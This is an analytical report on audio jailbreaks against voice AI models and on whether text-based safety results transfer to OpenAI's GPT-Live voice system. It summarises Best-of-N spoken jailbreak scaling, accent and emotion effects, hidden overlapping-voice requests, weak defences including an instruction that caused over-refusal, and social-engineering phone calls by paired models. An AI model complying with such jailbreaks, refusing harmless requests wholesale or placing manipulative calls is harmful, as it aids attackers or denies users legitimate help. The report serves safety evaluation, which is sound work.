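Thousands of attempts need not cost much. If each exchange lasted 15 seconds, 7,200 of them would take 1,800 minutes and cost about $90 at OpenAI's price for GPT-Live-1. The risk of the provider noticing probably deters attackers more than the cost does.

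#### Predicting the success of a longer attack

An evaluator who can run only 1,000 attempts may want to estimate how often an attacker would succeed with more. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks the logarithm of the success rate by the same factor. Fitted to the first 1,000 audio attempts, the curve predicted the success rate at 7,200 with an average error of 2.5 percentage points.

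*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law, arguing that success depends on how widely requests differ in difficulty and that the curve gradually bends away from a fixed power law. Biroli fitted a statistical model with five parameters to results from up to 100 attempts and used it to predict results at 10,000. Under this model, the share of requests on which the attack still fails eventually falls faster than a power law implies, so a power-law forecast from a short test could understate the danger. The forecasts by Hughes and colleagues were indeed too low for the models that were easiest to attack. Biroli tested only small open text models, so it is not yet known whether the same curve describes speech.

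For safety decisions, the dispute matters less than whether evaluators report the success rate at several numbers of attempts and how many requests never succeeded. A single average can't show how much extra attempts would help an attacker.

### Do accent, emotion and language matter?

A speaker's accent, emotion, and apparent age or gender affect some models' safeguards, but the evidence is uneven. Cheng and colleagues (2025), cited in a survey by Feng and colleagues, found that certain accents made the SALMONN audio models noticeably less robust. Roh and colleagues (2025) had more success with attacks in synthetic non-native accents than in native ones. In an earlier experiment by Feng's team, moderately expressed emotion produced more harmful answers. Li and colleagues (2026) found that changing a speaker's apparent age or gender could substantially weaken safeguards.

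By contrast, accent made no difference to GPT-4o's refusals in OpenAI's tests, and in VoxSafeBench, changing the voice hardly affected whether models refused openly harmful requests. Both results come from requests without a jailbreak, most of which the models readily refused. A small shift caused by an accent may matter only when a jailbreak has already brought the model close to answering.

Synthetic accents also differ in clarity. When Wang and colleagues built VoxSafeBench, their check for transcription errors rejected 9.2% of clips in African English and 6.8% in Indian English, but 1.4% to 5.3% of clips in varieties of Chinese. Without such a check, an accent could look safe because the model misheard the clips.

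A model's refusal rate can vary widely between languages even when the prompts are typed. Kimi-Audio refused 78.0% of single-message jailbreaks in English and 54.1% in Chinese, while MiMo-Audio refused 22.5% in English and 39.7% in Chinese. A developer therefore has to test each language separately.

### When typing works better than speaking

Wang and colleagues gave models the same jailbreaks as text and as speech. Some jailbreaks used a single message, and others built up to the harmful request over several turns. The table shows how often models refused the English jailbreaks.

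| Model | Single message, typed | Single message, spoken | Several turns, typed | Several turns, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 78.0% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 43.6% | 44.2% | 12.5% | 19.2% |
| MiMo-Audio | 22.5% | 45.6% | 7.5% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.3% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.4% | 47.7% | 12.5% | 24.2% |

Speech was clearly safer than text for Gemini 3 Flash and MiMo-Audio, while Kimi-Audio was less safe when the single-message jailbreaks were spoken. After 7,200 attempts in the Best-of-N study, GPT-4o had given harmful answers to 87% of requests in text and 71% in speech, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate was 10 points higher in speech.

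Wang and colleagues think that the models prioritize helpfulness more in text, where they write longer and more detailed harmful answers, and more often give a short refusal in speech. Another possible reason is that some jailbreaks disguise their wording in ways that are lost when the text is read aloud. The scoring may also contribute, because it counts a vague deflection as a refusal, so a model that didn't fully understand a complicated spoken jailbreak could be counted as resisting it.

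Gemini 3 Flash correctly flagged 78.4% of the typed English jailbreaks when Wang and colleagues asked whether they were unsafe, but it refused only 17.4% of them. At least for this model, failure to recognize the danger isn't the main problem.

Sound also permits an attack with no close equivalent in text. In one test, one voice asked about something harmless, such as the weekend's weather, while another spoke a harmful request underneath. Depending on the model and language, 4.7% to 15.2% of responses were unsafe. For most models, more than 60% of the unsafe responses were to hidden requests that the model handled safely when they were played alone. That share is based on only 27 to 77 unsafe responses per model, so small differences between models mean little.

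### Why the studies disagree

Feng and colleagues tested only open models, with 3 to 30 billion parameters, and used synthetic speech. Wang and colleagues included closed models such as Gemini 3 Pro but also relied mostly on synthetic speech for these tests. Hughes and colleagues used human voices and mainly closed models, with Gemini's optional safety filter turned off. An attacker would also turn it off, but the results don't show how well a product that keeps the filter on would resist these attacks.

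The number of attempts varied even more, from one to 7,200. The studies also defined success differently. Hughes and colleagues counted any information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete, whereas Feng and colleagues required specific, usable help.

All of these results depend partly on whether the model understood the audio. Feng and colleagues remade recordings that a speech recogniser transcribed too inaccurately, so that attacks were less likely to fail because of unclear speech. But a recording that is clear to a recogniser may still confuse the model under attack. As discussed earlier, a model that didn't comply may have misunderstood the request rather than refused it.

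None of the three studies tested a full-duplex model like GPT-Live. GPT-Live has automatic checks that might stop an attack the voice model alone would miss.

### How well do defences work?

The early attacks seemed fairly easy to detect. Carlini and colleagues built a detector that identified hidden commands with 99.8% accuracy. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) describes another detector, EarArray, which identified inaudible commands with 99.0% accuracy by relying on ultrasound fading faster than ordinary sound. Even 99.8% accuracy may be too low for a busy product. If one command in 100,000 were an attack and the detector wrongly flagged 0.2% of normal commands, it would raise about 200 false alarms for each real attack. Neither detector would stop a harmful request spoken in an ordinary voice.

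Against the newer attacks, Feng and colleagues tested the two defences described earlier, a guard model called VoiceShield and a written instruction.

| Attack | No defence | VoiceShield | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard jailbreak wording | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request buried among harmless tasks | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Varied style | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
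| Varied signal | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |

VoiceShield stopped nearly all the attacks that used standard jailbreak wording but did very little against attacks that varied in style. The written instruction worked better overall, but it made the models refuse nearly half of harmless requests.

The separation formula used earlier helps show whether a defence recognises harm better or just refuses more. For role-play, separation rose only from about 1.3 to 1.5 with VoiceShield and to 1.4 with the instruction, so most of the gain came from refusing more of everything. For standard jailbreak wording, VoiceShield raised separation from about 1.9 to 3.2, a real improvement in recognising harm. These estimates count every harmless answer to a harmful request as a refusal. They also use plain harmless requests, and a better test would put harmless requests into role-play too.

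A defence that helps on average can also fail on a particular model. With the written instruction, the success rate of varied style against MOSS-Audio 4B rose from 12% to 22%, and that of buried requests against Voxtral Small rose from 39% to 50%. With 100 requests per model, chance could explain some of these increases, but a developer still has to test a defence on the model that will use it.

Other defences in the survey add random noise to disrupt optimised sounds, move the model's internal state towards refusal, or train the model on adversarial recordings. Adding noise makes sense against fragile adversarial examples, but it won't help when a clearly spoken story is itself the danger. Luo and colleagues conclude that defences for audio models remain limited and mostly react to known attacks, while research on attacks is much further ahead.

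A provider can also limit the number of attempts someone makes. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, stopping an attacker after 10 attempts instead of 100 would cut their chance of succeeding at least once from about 63% to 10%. The provider would have to recognise when differently altered recordings contain the same request, and the attacker could still open more accounts. A limit also can't protect an open model that the attacker runs on their own computer.

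## When can a developer rely on old text results instead of testing again?

A developer can safely skip a test if no plausible result would change what the developer does next. By that standard, OpenAI was right not to run self-improvement tests on GPT-Live in July 2026. It had weaker grounds for assuming that a text model's safeguards would work just as well when a voice model passed on the requests. Company policies and EU rules don't settle such cases, because even those that mention modality leave the developer to judge whether a new modality matters.

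### OpenAI's argument for GPT-Live

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders who recommend what protections a launch needs, reviewed GPT-Live before its release. It concluded that neither GPT-Live-1 nor the mini version could plausibly reach the High level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement when working without delegation. OpenAI ran no self-improvement tests, because the voice models were less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several measures of intelligence. Its argument has four premises:

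1. On their own, the voice models are too weak to reach High.
2. When they delegate, the safeguards of the model doing the work still apply.
3. The voice models have few tools of their own and can't run code.
4. The voice model and the backend together are no more dangerous than the backend alone.

OpenAI states the first three. It leaves the last one unstated, but the argument needs it, because callers use the two models together.

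Besides using automatic monitors that can end a call, OpenAI can make the service worse for someone who repeatedly abuses it, or act against the person's account. It also promised to reassess its cybersecurity safeguards before giving the voice models more tools.

### Is a weaker model less dangerous?

For self-improvement, a developer can almost certainly rely on old text results. A model reaches High in this category if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. A voice model that can't run code and reasons less well than GPT-5.5 Thinking is very unlikely to have that effect, so testing it would almost certainly not have changed the decision.

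The comparison with GPT-5.5 Thinking is weaker evidence than it seems, though. The less capable voice models should be below High in self-improvement if GPT-5.5 Thinking is, but they might have reached High if it has. The GPT-Live system card doesn't give GPT-5.5 Thinking's level in this category, so the conclusion depends mostly on how far behind it the voice models are.

A small gap in general ability would be poor evidence that the weaker model is also less dangerous. If general ability and dangerous ability both followed a bell curve across models, with a correlation of 0.9, a model one standard deviation below another in general ability would still beat it in dangerous ability about 7% of the time. With a gap of two standard deviations, that falls to about 0.2%. OpenAI ran the card's published evaluations with delegation switched on, to match how people would use the product. The results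 therefore don't show how weak the voice models are by themselves, and outsiders can't check the size of the gap.

General ability is a less reliable guide in biology, where the High level depends on what a novice can do with the model's help. A weaker model that can watch the novice work might help more than a stronger one that only writes, as the YouTube ratings in the laboratory trial suggest. That possibility didn't undermine the July decision, because GPT-Live couldn't take video or screen sharing at launch. But OpenAI was already working on both, and adding either would be a good reason to test again.

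Low ability is not evidence that a model's safeguards work, because a weaker model may be worse at recognising harmful requests and so may fail to refuse them.

OpenAI has a more careful rule for a closer pair of models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more computation running in parallel. According to the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's, but tests Pro separately where the extra computation could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed. GPT-Live is a different model from GPT-5.5, with different inputs and outputs, so there is less reason to treat GPT-5.5's results as a proxy for what GPT-Live does on its own.

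### Do safeguards survive the handoff?

The GPT-5.5 that does GPT-Live's delegated work has the same training as the GPT-5.5 that people type to, but the request it receives may be different. For example, a caller might name a dangerous microbe at the start of a call and ask ten minutes later why the culture keeps dying. If GPT-Live passes on only "The user's culture keeps dying at the second step, suggest fixes", the request gives GPT-5.5 no reason to refuse.

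Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose the backend gives harmful help with 2% of dangerous requests when it has the full context, and with 30% when a summary has dropped the dangerous part. If one summary in ten does that, the overall rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%.

The safeguards' failure rate has more than doubled, although nobody has changed the backend. But GPT-Live may refuse a request before delegating it. If it refused 80% of requests, regardless of whether the backend would also refuse them, only about 1% would get harmful help, and the voice system would be safer than the text one. Rephrasing a request could also remove the role-play or flattery that makes a jailbreak work. A developer can't tell in advance whether these effects would outweigh the increase in failures.

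Lost context should be less of a problem in ChatGPT, where the two models share the conversation, than in products where developers choose what to pass on.

There is some direct evidence that the whole system refuses well. GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 on requests about illicit behaviour with delegation on, which reflects both models and the handoff between them. But the card gives no separate result for biology or cybersecurity, the two areas where OpenAI relies on inherited safeguards, and neither is among the red-teaming topics it names.

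A backend might pass on other safeguards besides refusals. OpenAI's case that it is protected against malicious users rests on up to three claims: that they can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. How well each claim transfers depends on the product. In ChatGPT, the speaker usually has an account that OpenAI can suspend. On a restaurant's phone line, the account belongs to the developer or the restaurant, and the caller may be anonymous. Monitoring can still flag the call, but suspending the account would penalize the account holder instead of the caller. A backend limited to vetted customers could also end up serving anyone who calls.

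### What changed after July

On 10 September, OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to outside developers, who choose the backend, the tools and the software that connects them. The backend can be a model from another company or GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had rated Critical in cybersecurity about a week earlier. Opening the model to developers changed several premises of the July argument, even though the voice model itself was the same.

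If the backend is Astra, the inheritance argument still works in principle, because Astra has its own, stronger safeguards. If the backend is another company's model, OpenAI's safety results for its own backends don't apply. A developer could connect an open model that had been modified to stop refusing harmful requests. GPT-Live or OpenAI's monitors would then have to catch the harmful requests and answers.

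Tools raise a similar problem. OpenAI promised to reassess before giving the voice models more tools. In the developer version, the backend makes the tool calls rather than the voice model, so OpenAI may have technically kept that promise, but a caller can still use the tools by speaking. In OpenAI's read-only Codex sample, the agent never asks for approval. If a developer let it change files and forgot to alter that setting, it would edit them on a spoken instruction without asking anyone.

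The launch announcement doesn't mention a new risk assessment, though OpenAI may have done one. Later versions had more documentation. GPT-Live-1.1, for example, has its own system card. 凤凰网 reports that this version has run ChatGPT's voice mode for Plus and Pro subscribers since 15 October.

An earlier launch shows that tools can affect a risk decision. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model in the same family as o3 with a browser, a terminal for running code and access to services such as Google Drive. According to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry, which it had not done with o3. The agent was also a new model, so the tools may not have been the only reason for the change.

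#### Can the pair do more than its stronger half?

With only typed commands, Astra can write a convincing message to a company's help desk, but it can't call and talk someone into resetting a password. With GPT-Live and a phone line, it can try. If a cyberattack depends on that call, the two models together could succeed where Astra alone would fail, and testing each model separately wouldn't reveal this.

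OpenAI's framework already links long-range autonomy to social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or information. It describes long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". However, long-range autonomy is only a Research Category, so OpenAI studies it without setting a High or Critical threshold.

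Older cascaded systems could already make such calls, but GPT-Live may make them more convincing and easier to set up. A test could simulate an attack in which one step is a phone call to a volunteer playing the help desk. Developers could run it with GPT-Live and then with an ordinary speech synthesiser to see what the new voice adds.

### The case for reuse and the case for retesting

The best argument for reusing results is that developers can't test every combination of models. Three voice models and five possible backends make 15 pairs, before counting tools, and nobody could repeat an eight-week laboratory trial for each pair before the next model came out. OpenAI cites frequent releases as a reason to rely on scalable automated tests, with occasional deeper studies to check them. It also expects most launches to need few new safeguards. Confirming that weak models are weak also leaves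 experts less time to examine strong ones.

A developer can also test fewer pairs by testing each voice model only with the most capable backend it may use. If that pair's dangerous capabilities are low enough, those of pairs with weaker backends probably are too. This shortcut doesn't work for refusals, because a weaker backend may refuse less reliably.

The best argument for retesting is that the most doubtful premise is also one of the cheapest to check. An evaluator could type a set of harmful requests to the backend, speak the same requests to GPT-Live, and record what GPT-Live passes on. In the example above, about 650 requests by each route would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4.8%. At five cents a minute, 650 two-minute calls would cost $65, plus backend charges. Writing the requests and grading the answers would cost much more, but a developer can reuse that work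 for the next pair.

OpenAI already tests such pairs for usefulness. It gave GPT-Live-1, with Astra behind it, 97 spoken banking tasks that involve looking up information and using account tools. A similar test with harmful requests would show whether the pair moves money when it shouldn't.

OpenAI could reasonably reuse its judgement about self-improvement as long as the voice models stayed weak and couldn't run code. For biology and cybersecurity, it should have tested the refusals through the handoff, since a bad result could have changed what GPT-Live passes on or what the monitors look for. When the backend changed, OpenAI needed to revisit the July decision even though the voice model was the same. OpenAI designed GPT-Live to continuously use the latest models, so the inherited safeguards will keep changing too.

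### What company policies require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't address. This includes a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as "significant new features", if the change means the old reports no longer reasonably apply. The framework doesn't list modality as a trigger for testing, but adding voice could qualify as such a change. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

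GPT-Live shows how much the decision to test a model depends on the word "plausible". Every model the framework covers must undergo automated capability tests before release, but a model with no plausible chance of reaching a threshold can fall outside the framework and skip them. OpenAI therefore has to judge a model's dangerous abilities before deciding whether to measure them, and the framework doesn't specify how much evidence that judgment requires.

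Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it. For later versions, it checks whether abilities have changed materially, looking at the model's origin, size, modality and scores on general benchmarks. It repeats the full assessment only if the model has meaningful new capabilities or performs much better, and if Google believes this could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google would therefore consider added speech in its check, but might not repeat the full assessment.

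Another advantage of Google's rule is that it compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment, rather than the one just before it. If ten updates each made a model 3% better at something dangerous, no single update would look important, but the total gain would be about 34%. OpenAI's framework covers small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains, but it does not specify which earlier version to compare them with.

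The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, called for a full assessment when a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last model assessed, or when six months' worth of better training and elicitation methods had built up. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. These triggers are easy to check, but neither would apply if a developer added voice to a tested model, which can be done with little extra compute.

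#### Persuasion and manipulation

The companies differ most on persuasion, the ability that a voice seems most likely to affect. OpenAI's framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In April 2025, OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't fit and said it would handle the risk by banning the use of its products for political manipulation and by investigating misuse. The revised framework as a whole split safety experts, with some praising its clearer risk categories and others raising concerns (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) still leaves persuasion out of its tracked categories.

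Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough to likely cause additional severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory and may change it substantially. Google DeepMind (2026) tests for this ability by randomly assigning people to a model explicitly told to steer them, a model not explicitly told to, or a comparison without AI, and then measuring changes in their attitudes and behaviour. The threshold applies to speech as well as text, but since nobody has reliably measured how much a voice adds to persuasion, a low result in text wouldn't show that a speaking model is below the threshold.

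OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with EU and Californian rules, does list manipulation as a risk. It also sets a much lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may handle manipulation better than testing beforehand, so adding a voice wouldn't by itself lead to a persuasion test. Monitoring may catch an influence campaign that uses OpenAI's products, but without a control group it can't easily show whether a voice makes each conversation more persuasive.

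### What EU rules require

Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act lists the criteria the European Commission considers when it decides whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. They include the model's input and output modalities, size, training compute and number of users. These criteria help determine which models face the strictest duties, but they don't require a developer to repeat a test after adding speech.

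The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, deals with changes more directly. Its safety chapter, as published in July 2025, lists the ability to process several modalities among the capabilities that can contribute to systemic risk. Signatories must update their report on a model if something, such as further training or access to new tools, materially undermines their reasons for accepting its risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise commits the company to recording the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. For GPT-Live, a stronger backend and live video would both be such conditions.

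The Code also has a stricter version of the weaker-model argument. A company can skip independent outside evaluation for a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed. Besides showing lower benchmark scores, the company must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen, and know of no difference in the model's design, abilities or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk. GPT-Live working alone would probably meet these conditions for self-improvement. They would be hard to meet for manipulation, because a convincing voice is a new way to cause harm.

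| Text | Does it name modality? | What calls for a new assessment or report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | No | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address |
| Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* | Yes, as one trait to check | New abilities that could undermine the reasons for accepting a risk |
| Anthropic's policy, 2025 version | No | Four times the effective compute, or six months of better methods |
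| AI Act, Annex XIII | Yes, for classifying models | It doesn't cover retesting |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Yes, as a possible source of risk | Changes that undermine the reasons for accepting a risk |

Naming modality in a safety framework makes it harder for a developer to overlook a new voice or camera, but it doesn't let outsiders check the developer's decision about whether to test again. An independent commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes several of Google's changes but criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. OpenAI's decision on GPT-Live has the same weakness. OpenAI published its reasons, which are mostly good, but not the voice models' scores without delegation, which would let others judge whether the models were as weak as OpenAI believed.
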